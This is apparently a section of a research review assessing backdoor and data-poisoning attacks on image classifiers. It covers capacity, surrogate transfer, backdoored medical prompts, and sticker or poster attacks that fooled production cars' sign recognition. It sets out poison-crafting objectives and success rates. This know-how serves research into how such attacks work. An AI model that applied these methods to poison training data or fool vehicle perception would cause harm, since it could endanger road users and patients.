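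Experiments on a defence suggest that simple triggers need very little capacity. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds a side network meant to absorb the backdoor during training so that the main network doesn't learn it. On CIFAR-10, the size of the side network hardly mattered for a plain patch or a faint picture blended into the image. It mattered more for triggers that warp the image or change from one image to the next. For the changing triggers, the ASR stayed high with smaller side networks, which failed to absorb the backdoor, but fell to nearly zero with a large one.

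Both explanations may therefore be right, but for different triggers. Almost any network has enough capacity to learn a bright square, but a complicated trigger can use up the capacity of a small network. This would also explain why the thin VGG-9 had trouble with the Southwest planes.

### An experiment that changes only width

A researcher could test this by multiplying the number of filters in every layer of ResNet18 by 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1 and 2, which gives networks with about 0.18, 0.7, 2.8, 11 and 45 million parameters. The number of layers, the images and the length of training would stay the same. The researcher should tune the learning rate (the size of each training step) for each width on clean data, because a rate that suits a narrow network may not suit a wide one. The task should be easy enough for even the narrowest network to do well on clean images, so that a failed attack doesn't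 simply reflect a poor classifier.

For each width, the researcher would poison 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 images and estimate how many it takes to reach an ASR of 50%. Comparing this number across widths is more informative than comparing ASRs at one poisoning rate, because a high rate can hide a real difference. The test should include a plain square, a warped image and a trigger that changes from image to image. It also needs about ten runs per setting, given how much the 5-million-parameter contrastive models varied:

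$$5 \text{ widths} \times 6 \text{ amounts of poison} \times 3 \text{ triggers} \times 10 \text{ runs} = 900 \text{ trainings}$$

That is less than a tenth of the number Abad and colleagues ran. Wider networks should need fewer poisoned images if spare capacity is what matters, especially for the complicated triggers. If the shortcut matters more, the plain square should need about the same number at every width.

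A second test could keep the width fixed and use up the network's spare capacity by adding clean images with random labels, which the network can only memorise. If the backdoor then needs much more poisoned data, capacity is probably the limit. The researcher would also have to check that accuracy on ordinary images hadn't fallen, since random labels can disrupt learning in general.

The results would show when a small network can stand in for a larger one of the same design. If the plain square needed about the same number of poisoned images at every network size from 0.7 to 45 million parameters, researchers could estimate that number on the small network. If wider networks needed fewer, experiments on small networks would underestimate the risk, especially from attackers who can poison only a few images.

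## Do attacks built on one network work on another?

Some attacks work on almost any network because the attacker doesn't use a model to build them. In the main example, the attacker adds a fixed trigger to some of the training data and changes the labels, and any network trained on that data may learn the trigger. Other attackers compute their poison with a surrogate model, and that poison can fail when the victim's network has a different design. Recent attacks of this kind transfer much better than those of 2020, even from convolutional networks to transformers.

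### Whether the attacker needs a model

Gu and colleagues did not need a model to design their bright-pixel trigger, so it can work on a different classifier without anything transferring between models. The victim's network only has to learn to associate the pixel with the wrong label.

Whether an attack works on another network depends on that network and on how the victim trains it. *BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a fixed patch on four medical models that match images with text. Training kept the models frozen and changed only a prompt, a short series of learned numbers placed before the class names. The attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 15% for QuiltNet on images of bowel tissue to 100% for BioMedCLIP on chest X-rays.

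In clean-label attacks, the attacker usually computes changes to the images with a surrogate network. Abbasi and colleagues describe these attacks as manipulating a model's internal representations. If the victim's network represents images differently, the changes may have no more effect than random noise.

A surrogate can also do the less delicate job of choosing target classes. In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) used a plain white square as the trigger, with different targets for different classes. They used a surrogate only to group similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and to pair each group with a class it represented very differently, such as trucks.

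The choice of surrogate had little effect on the attack success rate (ASR). The victim was always ResNet18, and the surrogate was ResNet18, VGG16 or MobileNetV2. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and five target classes, the ASR was between 86.2% and 87.7% for every surrogate. Across all the poisoning rates, using a surrogate with a different architecture from the victim's changed the ASR by at most 3.28 percentage points. Most networks probably represent cats as more similar to dogs than to trucks, whereas the tiny pixel changes that mislead a network depend much more on its weights.

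### Poisons computed with a surrogate

Much of the early evidence comes from triggerless poisoning. The attacker picks one image in advance, such as a particular photograph of a bird, and slightly alters some of the dog pictures in the training set so that a network trained on them will label that bird a dog. This is not a backdoor attack, because the attacker never alters a test image, but clean-label backdoors use similar methods, so these experiments are still useful for understanding transfer.

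In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) estimated how each change to a dog picture would affect the trained network. An exact calculation would trace the effect through all of training, which takes far too much computation. They instead simulated two training steps, checked how close the surrogate was to mislabelling the bird, adjusted the dog pictures, and repeated this 60 times. Poisons computed with one surrogate worked only for that surrogate's current weights, so they used 24 surrogates at different stages of training.

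Huang, Geiping and colleagues altered 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 images. Poisons built with ResNet20 worked more than 70% of the time on networks of other designs, but poisons built with VGG13 did much worse on ResNet20. They suggest this is because VGG13 lacks batch normalisation, and batch normalisation may make poisons less specific to the surrogate used to build them.

They also tried the attack on Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trained a model on a customer's images without revealing its design. They uploaded CIFAR-10 with poisons built on ResNet20 and trained 20 models, two for each of ten target birds. With 0.5% of the images poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 15% of the time.

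Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found a method that needs far less computation. They start with a trained surrogate and calculate two gradients, which show how its parameters would have to change to reduce a loss. The first, $g_{\text{target}}$, is for giving the target image the attacker's label. The second, $g_{\text{poison}}$, is for learning the poisoned images with their correct labels. They then alter the poisoned images to minimise:

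$$\mathcal{B} = 1 - \frac{\langle g_{\text{target}},\, g_{\text{poison}} \rangle}{\lVert g_{\text{target}} \rVert \, \lVert g_{\text{poison}} \rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so $\mathcal{B}$ is zero when they point the same way. Training on the poisons then also moves the victim's model towards mislabelling the target image. The method can poison ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs, in under four hours on one graphics card. The same researchers estimate that MetaPoison would take more than 500 days.

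The next table gives their success rates on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned. Each row uses a different set of surrogates.

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNetV2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two each of ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and VGG11 | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Adding more copies of ResNet-18 to the surrogates did not improve the attack on VGG11, but including VGG11 itself raised the success rate from 8% to 35%. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's design can therefore use several designs as surrogates, though this helps less if the victim uses one the attacker hasn't thought of.

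Geiping and colleagues also tested AutoML, using a poisoned ImageNet and a ResNet-18 surrogate. The attacker's label was among the model's five most likely answers in all five runs, but first in only one. They tested a single target image and had to allow larger changes to the poisoned images than in their other ImageNet experiments. Both AutoML tests date from 2020, so they are weak evidence about current services.

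### Attacks that worked only on the small network

*Witches' Brew* also compared four poisoning methods on ResNet-18 and on a small convolutional network with about 1.1 million parameters, estimated from its layer sizes. The comparison shows whether a finding on the small network carries over to a network ten times larger. It does not test attack transfer, because the attacker and victim used the same design.

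| Poisoning method | Small network, 1.1 million parameters | ResNet-18, 11 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching (*Witches' Brew*) | 86.3% | 90.0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 78.8% | 3.8% |
| Poison Frogs | 52.5% | 1.3% |
| MetaPoison | 35.0% | 42.5% |

On the small network, Bullseye Polytope looks almost as good as gradient matching and much better than MetaPoison, but it almost never works on ResNet-18. Bullseye Polytope and Poison Frogs are designed to make the network's internal features for the poisons resemble those for the target image, an approach meant for victims who start with a trained network and barely change its features. The comparison isn't perfect, because all the methods except MetaPoison could alter each pixel twice as much on the small network.

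The best version of an attack can depend on the network's size. Geiping and colleagues found that the attack was stronger on thin ResNets when it matched the length of the gradients as well as their direction, while matching only the direction worked very well on larger classifiers. A researcher who tuned the attack on a thin network could choose the wrong version for a wide one.

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) found similar problems in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, which re-created four published attacks, two triggerless and two backdoor, and changed one condition at a time. In settings close to the original ones, the attacks succeeded 69% to 92% of the time. Three of the four were first tested on variants of AlexNet or on a narrow ResNet, which few people would deploy. The success rate of one backdoor, the hidden-trigger attack, fell from 69% to 18% when the victim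 used ResNet-18.

Data augmentation, the common practice of randomly cropping and flipping training images, also weakened the attacks. It cut the success rates of the two triggerless attacks from 92% to 51% and from 88% to 19%. However, an attacker can prepare for this by including random crops and flips in their own calculations. When Geiping and colleagues did so, the success rate of gradient matching against a victim using augmentation rose from 32.5% to 91.3%.

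The two backdoors did even worse when Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks from scratch, poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and kept the changes to each image small. The attacks succeeded 0% to 4% of the time on ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and VGG11. These figures apply to clean-label attacks with computed poisons, so they don't contradict the high success rates of fixed triggers with wrong labels.

### Why some attacks transfer

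Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explain transfer by how vulnerable the target is and how closely the surrogate resembles it. Evasion attacks give the simplest version of the argument. Suppose an attacker can change an image by a total length of at most $\varepsilon$. The surrogate's gradient $g_s$ (taken here with respect to the pixels) points in the direction that raises its loss fastest, so the attacker moves the image that way. If the change is small, the target's loss rises by about:

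$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon\, \lVert g_t \rVert \cos(g_s, g_t)$$

Here $g_t$ is the target's gradient. Its length measures how sensitive the target is to small changes, and the cosine measures how similar the harmful changes are for the two models. If the cosine is 0.3, the attack raises the target's loss 30% as much as an attacker with full access could. If the cosine is zero, the attack has no effect on the target, however well it works on the surrogate.

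How well an attack transfers also depends on the surrogate's complexity. A complex surrogate can have a very uneven loss, with many small peaks that other models don't share. An input found at one of these peaks fools the surrogate and little else. A simpler surrogate has a smoother loss, so a change that fools it is more likely to work on other models. Demontis and colleagues illustrate this with an input computed on a simple model that fools both a simple and a complex target.

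This favours simple surrogates for evasion attacks, but a simple model is not necessarily small. Demontis and colleagues varied complexity largely through regularisation, the penalty on complicated solutions, so a large network with a strong penalty can be simpler in this sense than a small network without one. For poisoning, they found that the best surrogate generally had about as much regularisation as the target. However, they studied poisoning that lowers a model's overall accuracy, mostly on classifiers much simpler than modern networks, so the result may not hold for backdoors.

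The neural-network experiments don't show a clear advantage for small surrogates either. MetaPoison's poisons transferred better from ResNet20 to the much larger VGG13 than in the other direction. ResNet20 usually has about 270,000 parameters, while VGG13 has more than 9 million in its convolutional layers alone. The theory might suggest this result, but batch normalisation could explain it equally well. In *Witches' Brew*, adding surrogates with the victim's architecture made a big difference to the attack on VGG11. Resemblance to the target therefore seems at least as important as simplicity.

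### A trigger that works on unfamiliar networks

More recent attacks target weaknesses that many networks share. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, compute one faint pattern and blend it into every image they want to attack. They adjust the pattern until a surrogate network produces similar internal features for all the triggered images, whatever the images show. This should place the images in the sparse region between classes, where a few poisoned examples can move the boundary a long way. The attacker then adds those examples to the victim's training data, with or without changing their labels.

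The attack, called Eminence, needs only 0.01% of the training data, which is five images in CIFAR-10. Feng and colleagues report an attack success rate of 94% to 100% on convolutional networks when the attacker's model and data both differed from the victim's, though the results they list for this case are all at least 99%. These rates are far higher than in the 2020 experiments, where a mismatched design could cut success to 8%.

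Eminence uses a computed trigger, so part of its success could come from evasion rather than poisoning. A pattern that gives every image similar features might make even a network trained on clean data assign them all the same label. A researcher could separate the two effects by testing the trigger on such a network, as Gu and colleagues did with their yellow square.

Feng and colleagues report a loss of clean accuracy below 0.5%, but their convolutional networks lost between 2.2 and 7.6 percentage points on TinyImageNet. Ten poisoned images out of 100,000 should hardly affect clean accuracy, so something else may have differed between the clean and backdoored training runs. Feng and colleagues also state that a fixed patch needs a 7% poisoning rate to exceed a 90% attack success rate, but Wang, Tian and colleagues reached 87.8% on CIFAR-10 and ResNet18 with a white square on 0.2% of the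 images. Eminence's advantage over a fixed patch may therefore be smaller than it appears.

### Backdoors that transfer better in one direction

Khan and colleagues studied a different kind of transfer in their medical models. Their attacker trains a prompt and a faint noise trigger together on one model, then someone uses both on another model without further training. This could happen if a hospital downloaded a prompt from a public repository. To measure the loss, they use the backdoor accuracy difference (BAD):

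$$\text{BAD} = \text{ASR of an attack built on the target} - \text{ASR of the transferred attack}$$

A BAD near zero means the transferred attack works as well as one made for that model. The clean accuracy difference (CAD), calculated the same way, shows whether the model still classifies ordinary images well with the transferred prompt.

Backdoors built on MedCLIP, a model for chest X-rays, were almost fully effective on BioMedCLIP, with a BAD below 0.1. Backdoors built on BioMedCLIP became much weaker on MedCLIP. Between PLIP and QuiltNet, two models for tissue images, backdoors transferred about equally well in both directions, but how well depended on the dataset. On one dataset the backdoor still worked (BAD near zero), but the prompt classified clean images noticeably worse (substantial CAD). A hospital that checked clean accuracy might reject such a prompt before the backdoor did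 any harm.

The difference in vulnerability that Demontis and colleagues describe could explain the uneven transfer between the chest X-ray models. A fixed patch had an attack success rate of 94% to 100% on BioMedCLIP but only 28% to 51% on MedCLIP with the same three datasets. BioMedCLIP seems easier to backdoor by any method, so an attack built on another network doesn't have to match it closely. Khan and colleagues don't test this explanation. If it is right, an attack that transfers from a small network to a large one may be better evidence of the large network's weakness than of any similarity between the two.

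### Convolutional networks and transformers

Many of the newest driving models are transformers, so an attack built on a convolutional network would have to work on a very different design. Feng and colleagues tested this by building an attack on ResNet-34, a convolutional network, and using it against a vision transformer (ViT). The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) when they relabelled the poisoned images.

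| Dataset | ViT surrogate, matching data | ResNet-34 surrogate, matching data | ResNet-34 surrogate, different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% | 93.5% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100.0% | 92.1% | 91.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 100.0% | 98.6% | 97.1% |

On the first two datasets, changing the surrogate's design lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 6 to 8 percentage points, and changing its data as well lowered it by less than one more. Across three kinds of transformer, with and without relabelling, the ASR was between 87.4% and 99.6% when both the model and the data were mismatched. Transformers are therefore somewhat harder to attack using a convolutional surrogate, but they are still vulnerable.

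A federated study found a larger difference between designs. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, argue that some networks preserve a trigger's signal from layer to layer while others weaken it. Their trigger is a faint fractal, a pattern that repeats at several scales. They define two measures:

$$\text{SRS}(f, \delta) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \alpha_l \left\lVert \frac{\partial f^{(l)}(x+\delta)}{\partial \delta} \right\rVert_2 \qquad\qquad \text{SCC}(f) = \frac{\text{SRS}(f, \delta_{\text{fractal}})}{\text{SRS}(f, \delta_{\text{static}})}$$

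Structural response sensitivity (SRS) is a weighted sum of how strongly each layer's output, $f^{(l)}$, responds to a small change in the trigger $\delta$. The weights $\alpha_l$ are larger for deep layers and for layers with shortcuts between them. The structural compatibility coefficient (SCC) is the ratio of the network's SRS for the fractal to its SRS for an ordinary fixed trigger. If the SRS is 12 for the fractal and 10 for the fixed trigger, the SCC is 1.2, so the network responds more strongly to the fractal.

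In simulations with 100 clients and CIFAR-10, the attack reached a success rate (ASR) of 85% on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, the design behind the chest X-ray network CheXNet, with about 5% of the data poisoned. ViT-Base needed about 12% poisoned data to reach the same rate. ViT-Base has roughly 86 million parameters and DenseNet-121 about 7 million, so the larger network was harder to backdoor. Shallow convolutional networks had a low SCC, and their ASR dropped quickly with less poisoned data. A researcher who tested this trigger only on a shallow network would underestimate the risk to ResNet-18.

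The SCC and the ASR had a correlation of 0.91 across designs, but only a handful of designs were tested, and the attack itself uses the SCC to pick malicious clients and set the trigger's strength, which could create part of the correlation. Wang, Shen and colleagues also define the SCC using layer outputs but estimate it from parameter gradients. The paper's conclusion describes a different attack, with a different name and different results. It is plausible that a network's connections affect a backdoor, but other researchers should reproduce these figures before anyone uses the SCC to predict risk.

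### Which small-network results carry over

Results carry over best for fixed triggers with relabelled examples. If a small network learns to respond to a yellow square, a larger network trained on the same data probably will too, as long as its training changes enough of its parameters. The attack success rate may still differ. This is also the easiest case to check, because the researcher can reuse the same poisoned images to train the larger network. The same should apply when a surrogate only helps to choose the target classes.

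Results from clean-label attacks with computed poisons are the riskiest to generalise. Bullseye Polytope's fall from 78.8% to 3.8% shows that success on a small network may not carry over to a larger one. A failed transfer is also weak evidence of safety, since the attacker might succeed with a better mix of surrogates. Researchers should test every surrogate-victim pair across several network designs, including at least one transformer, which means 16 pairs for four designs.

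Computed triggers such as Eminence fall between these cases. A convolutional surrogate can be enough to attack a transformer, but the success rate on networks with the surrogate's architecture probably overestimates the success rate on the transformer. A small image classifier can't be used to study backdoors in prompts because it has no prompt to attack.

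## Do attacks on small traffic-sign networks work on real cars?

Attacks designed on small traffic-sign networks sometimes work on real cars, but much less reliably than on the networks themselves. The tests on cars all used evasion attacks, in which researchers altered a sign or put up a fake one, rather than backdoors. These tests are still the most direct check on whether small networks are good proxies for deployed models, because researchers drove production cars past the signs and recorded what the cars recognised.

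### LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN

Two classifiers, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, became the standard targets. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues trained both for *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). They trained LISA-CNN on the 17 most common signs in LISA, a US dataset, and GTSRB-CNN on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has 43 classes. They replaced GTSRB's stop signs with American ones because they had no German stop sign to photograph. Both networks classify a picture cropped to a single sign.

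LISA-CNN has about 0.74 million parameters. Its design comes from CleverHans, a library of attack code, and has three convolutional layers and one dense layer. The layer sizes there give the following total for the convolutions:

$$(8^2 \times 3 \times 64 + 64) + (6^2 \times 64 \times 128 + 128) + (5^2 \times 128 \times 128 + 128) = 717{,}120$$

With 16 classes, the dense layer adds only 8,208 parameters. LISA-CNN therefore has 99% of its parameters in its convolutions, unlike the federated digit classifier, which has most of its parameters in one dense layer. GTSRB-CNN has about 16.6 million parameters, more than ResNet18, so it isn't a small network by that measure.

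Eykholt and colleagues wanted stickers that would work from many distances and angles. They searched for a change to the sign, $\delta$, that minimises:

$$\lambda \lVert M \cdot \delta \rVert_p + \text{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X}\, J\big(f(x + T(M \cdot \delta)),\, y^{*}\big)$$

The mask $M$ limits the change to where the stickers will go, and the first term keeps the change small. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The last term is the network's average loss for the attacker's label $y^{*}$ over many pictures $x$ of the sign, and $T$ aligns the stickers with the sign in each picture.

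LISA-CNN classified a real stop sign with black and white stickers on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign from all 15 positions in the stationary test, up to 40 feet away, and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car. Against GTSRB-CNN, the attack succeeded 80% of the time in the stationary test and in 87.5% of the frames from the moving car.

The car's only role in these tests was to carry a smartphone camera. Eykholt and colleagues knew every weight in the networks they attacked, and they cropped each picture by hand. When they cropped the pictures partly at random, the stickers produced the attacker's label 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. They nonetheless argued that an attack that scored high in both kinds of test is "likely to be successful in commonly experienced physical conditions for cars".

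Other researchers kept using the same networks. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) tested a defence on the LISA-CNN design, with only 40 stop signs in the main test set. *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) reproduced the sticker attack on LISA-CNN with a success rate of 95.6%.

LISA-CNN was still in use in 2026, when Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues attacked it in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* with infrared patterns that people can't see but many cameras can. In a digital simulation of a fairly bright scene, the patterns made LISA-CNN read a stop sign as a speed limit 97% of the time. The rate for a simple network trained on German signs was 69%.

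### Eight networks under the same attack

Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner tested whether attack results on the standard networks hold for other networks in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024). They trained eight architectures on both LISA and GTSRB. Three were the sign classifiers LISA-CNN, GTSRB-CNN and CNN-STN, the last of which straightens and crops the sign before classifying it. The other five were general image networks, including MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2, which were designed for phones.

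They computed a separate attack for each network with full access to its weights, so the experiment shows whether a finding on one network holds for another, not whether an attack made for one network works on another. The method first finds the parts of the sign where changes affect the network most, then adjusts only those parts. An "inconspicuous" version favours greys so that the changes look like dirt or graffiti, while a "visible" version doesn't limit colour.

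The table shows how the networks trained on LISA classified a stop sign after the inconspicuous attack. The attacker wanted them to classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

| Network | Parameters | Label after the attack | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 0.73 million | 45 mph | 95.4% |
| CNN-STN | 0.85 million | 45 mph | 88.6% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 16.54 million | 45 mph | 79.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.29 million | 45 mph | 47.0% |
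| DenseNet-121 | 7.98 million | 45 mph | 35.4% |
| ResNet18 | 11.18 million | 45 mph | 30.9% |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.50 million | Stop | 86.4% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 2.28 million | Stop | 90.1% |

(Four of the counts, for EfficientNet-B0, DenseNet-121, MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2, match the usual versions with 1,000 classes, so the networks in the experiment may have been slightly smaller.)

LISA-CNN was the smallest network and the easiest to fool, but size doesn't explain the other results in the table. The largest network, GTSRB-CNN, came third, while ShuffleNetV2 resisted the attack with about a seventh as many parameters. MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2 also resisted the visible attack on the stop sign, but ResNet18 and DenseNet-121 classified it as a 45 mph sign with about 90% confidence.

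LISA-CNN would therefore have misled a researcher studying sign recognition on small devices, even though it is about the right size. The two phone networks, ShuffleNetV2 and MobileNetV2, gave nearly the opposite result. On ordinary LISA signs, MobileNetV2 matched LISA-CNN's accuracy of 99.7%, and ShuffleNetV2 reached 99.3%.

But the evidence for their resistance is thin. Pavlitska and colleagues attacked a stop sign and a 30 speed-limit sign, using the same attack settings on all eight networks. Settings that suit LISA-CNN may work poorly on MobileNetV2, and a better-tuned attack might fool it. The results on German signs are also harder to interpret, because some networks misclassified the unaltered signs.

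### The same network with different training data

Pavlitska and colleagues then printed the altered stop signs, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. They tested only the three sign classifiers this way, so the experiment doesn't show whether the phone networks would also resist a printed sign. The table gives the share of attacks that produced the attacker's label.

| Network | Training data | Inconspicuous attack | Visible attack |
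|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | LISA | 100% | 100% |
| LISA-CNN | GTSRB | 1.71% | 39.14% |
| GTSRB-CNN | LISA | 52.01% | 61.0% |
| GTSRB-CNN | GTSRB | 2.71% | 4.62% |
| CNN-STN | LISA | 0% | 0% |
| CNN-STN | GTSRB | 0% | 100% |

The inconspicuous attack always worked on LISA-CNN trained on American signs and almost never on the same architecture trained on German ones. The two versions differ by about 14,000 parameters, all in the dense layer, so capacity can't be the reason. Pavlitska and colleagues suspect that dataset size explains the difference. Their LISA subset has 6,834 images in 16 classes, while GTSRB, the German dataset, has 51,839 images in 43 classes. The number of classes and the look of the signs also differ, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

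Architecture also mattered. LISA-CNN and CNN-STN are almost the same size, but when both were trained on LISA, the printed attacks always fooled LISA-CNN but never fooled CNN-STN. CNN-STN had been easy to fool on screen, where the visible attack made it choose the wrong label with more than 99% confidence. The changes to its signs were so faint that printing and filming may have destroyed them, though this doesn't explain why the visible attack worked every time on the version trained on German signs.

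These percentages are less precise than they look because each comes from filming a printed sign as the camera approaches it, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A different printout, wall or lighting could change the result a great deal. But the drop from 100% to 1.71% is large enough to show that the name "LISA-CNN" alone doesn't specify what a researcher has tested.

Printed attacks can fool larger networks too. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers applied the method of Eykholt and colleagues to models other than those they tested, computing two bars to print for a 35 mph sign. They then photographed the sign with the bars from 76 to 458 centimetres away. Two ResNets and two transformers, including one of the same general kind as ViT-Base, classified it correctly in only 6 of 16 cases. The bars covered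 about 19% of the sign, so they may have caused errors partly by hiding the number.

### A production car in 2019

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) fooled a production car with signs designed on a simple research network. They trained two versions of a multi-scale convolutional network, from the same family as GTSRB-CNN, on German speed-limit signs, one for 32×32-pixel images and the other for 128×128. They had no access to the car's model and didn't know its design.

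The researchers expected fewer than 5% of their signs to work, and printing hundreds of full-size signs to find the good ones would have been impractical. So they showed about 1,500 candidates on a television and photographed them from several angles, at distances of 7 to 15 metres. A network of a different design classified the photographs. About 100 candidates fooled it in more than 90% of the views where it classified the original sign correctly, and the researchers picked the signs to print from these.

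Morgulis and colleagues placed the printed signs around a test track in the Negev desert and drove past them at 30 to 70 km/h for several laps. About 40% of the signs fooled the car's system, and those worked on almost every lap. The researchers counted a sign as successful if the car displayed the speed the attacker wanted or the system froze for about a minute, and as a failure if the car ignored it.

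The 40% applies only to signs that had survived the selection. If all 100 or so shortlisted signs had worked at that rate, the yield from the original candidates would have been:

$$\frac{100 \times 0.4}{1{,}500} \approx 2.7\%$$

The true yield could be higher, because some of the rejected signs might also have fooled the car. Still, this rough figure fits the researchers' low expectations. Selecting signs this way makes sense for an attacker, who needs only one that works, but it leaves out most of the failures that someone would need to count to estimate how often a result on a small network holds in a car.

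### Thirty combinations, two successes

In the broadest test, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published attacks on four commercial vehicles. Only 2 of 30 combinations worked (6.67%), whereas the attacks' original papers had reported 51.6% success on academic models. Both successes were against one car's stop-sign recognition, which the attacks fooled reliably.

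This is strong evidence against assuming that an attack on a research model will work on cars in general. It is weaker evidence about LISA-CNN in particular, because Wang, Xie and colleagues built the attacks on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, two detectors that find signs in a whole scene. Their task is much closer to the car's than LISA-CNN's is, and most of the attacks still failed.

One likely reason is that commercial systems store the signs they recognise. Once a car has recognised a sign at a certain place, it keeps displaying that sign until it has driven past, even if the camera loses sight of it. Wang, Xie and colleagues found this in many of today's systems and devised new measures of attack success that account for it.

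A simplified calculation shows how much memory can matter. Suppose the car gets $n$ independent looks at a sign, and the attack works on each look with probability $p$. To hide a real sign, the attack has to work every time. To make the car register a fake one, it has to work only once:

$$P(\text{hide}) = p^{n} \qquad\qquad P(\text{fake}) = 1 - (1 - p)^{n}$$

If a car looks at a sign 20 times, an attack that hides the sign on 90% of looks keeps it hidden throughout on only 12% of drives ($0.9^{20}$). A fake sign that works on just 10% of looks appears on the display on 88% of drives. Real looks aren't independent, because consecutive frames are similar, and a car may wait for several matching frames before it registers a sign. Both effects narrow the gap, but the fake sign should still succeed on more drives.

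Eykholt and colleagues' stickers failed to produce the 45 mph label in about 15% of the frames from the moving car. If LISA-CNN classified even a few of those frames as a stop sign, a car that remembers signs from earlier frames might have registered the stop sign anyway.

### A fake sign that worked on two cars

A newer attack did much better. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) made posters that look like logos or street art but that a car recognises as a sign. They adjusted the input of an image generator until YOLOv5 detected the intended sign in the poster. They then drove two production cars past the posters, ten times for each scenario, and the cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" sign in 97% of the runs. After each run, they drove away and made sure the sign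 had been cleared from the car's memory, so that it wouldn't inflate the result.

This attack has the easier goal, since a fake sign needs to fool the car only briefly. It also seems to depend less on which network was used to build it. Ma, Wang and colleagues compared it in simulation with an earlier attack that adjusts individual pixels to fool YOLOv3. The earlier attack made YOLOv3 see a stop sign 98.6% of the time, but succeeded only 0.5% to 20.4% of the time on seven other detectors. The new posters, built on YOLOv5, averaged 82.7% across all eight.

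The posters may transfer well because they still look somewhat like signs. For example, an attacker can imitate a speed-limit sign by starting from a picture of a real one and replacing the number with a robot. In a survey, 21% of people thought the new images showed a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs. A car that makes the same mistake may be responding to the shape and colours, which any sign detector has to learn. Ma, Wang and colleagues say they don't yet understand why the attack transfers, and they tested only two cars and two kinds of sign.

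The three tests on production cars measured different things, so their percentages don't form a ranking.

| Test | Attack built on | What the researchers tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgulis and colleagues | Multi-scale network for speed signs | Signs chosen from about 1,500 candidates, on one car | About 40% of printed signs worked |
| Wang, Xie and colleagues | YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | Published attacks, on four cars | 2 of 30 combinations worked |
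| Ma, Wang and colleagues | YOLOv5 | Posters that imitate signs, on two cars | 97% of runs worked |

None of the three teams built its attack on LISA-CNN. The simplest surrogate, the 2019 speed-sign network, did better than the 2024 detectors, but the cars, goals and selection of signs all differed. The table is no evidence that a larger surrogate makes an attack more likely to work on a car.

Some recent experiments use a car but not the car's own sign recognition. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) attached an infrared display to a 30 km/h sign and filmed it from a vehicle in an indoor car park, at no more than 10 km/h. It then ran the video through its own classifiers, which were trained on German signs. This test shows that the attack works on a moving camera, but not whether it would fool a production system. The same limitation applies to Eykholt and colleagues' test with a phone.

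### What carries over to backdoors

The attacks failed in 28 of 30 combinations, but that isn't evidence that cars would resist a backdoor. Those attacks depended on a surrogate resembling the car's model. An attacker who poisons the car maker's training data needs no surrogate and can use a plain yellow square as the trigger. For the same reason, MobileNetV2's resistance to computed stickers doesn't show that it would resist a backdoor.

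Successful attacks with altered signs don't show that backdoor attacks would work on real cars either. Morgulis and colleagues only had to print signs and put them up, while a backdoor attacker needs access to the training data or the training process. Tests with altered signs can't show how hard that access is to get.

The physical obstacles apply to both attacks. A full-size stop sign is about 76 centimetres wide, so if it fills an image 32 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 2.4 centimetres and a 7.6-centimetre Post-it note is about three pixels across. Zimmer and colleagues found that their classifier could still recognise signs only 18 pixels wide, and at that size the note would be less than two pixels across. A car could therefore recognise the stop sign from a distance at which the trigger is barely visible.

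If the car keeps the stop sign in memory after that first detection, a trigger that works perfectly at close range may take effect too late. Even if it doesn't, a backdoor meant to hide a sign has to work on nearly every look. In the simplified calculation with 20 looks, an attack success rate (ASR) of 99% per image keeps the sign hidden on only 82% of drives. A backdoor that makes the car detect a sign that isn't there could succeed with a far lower ASR. Researchers who report an ASR from single images should therefore say whether the attacker wants to hide a sign or create a false one, and measure the ASR again on video of an approaching sign.

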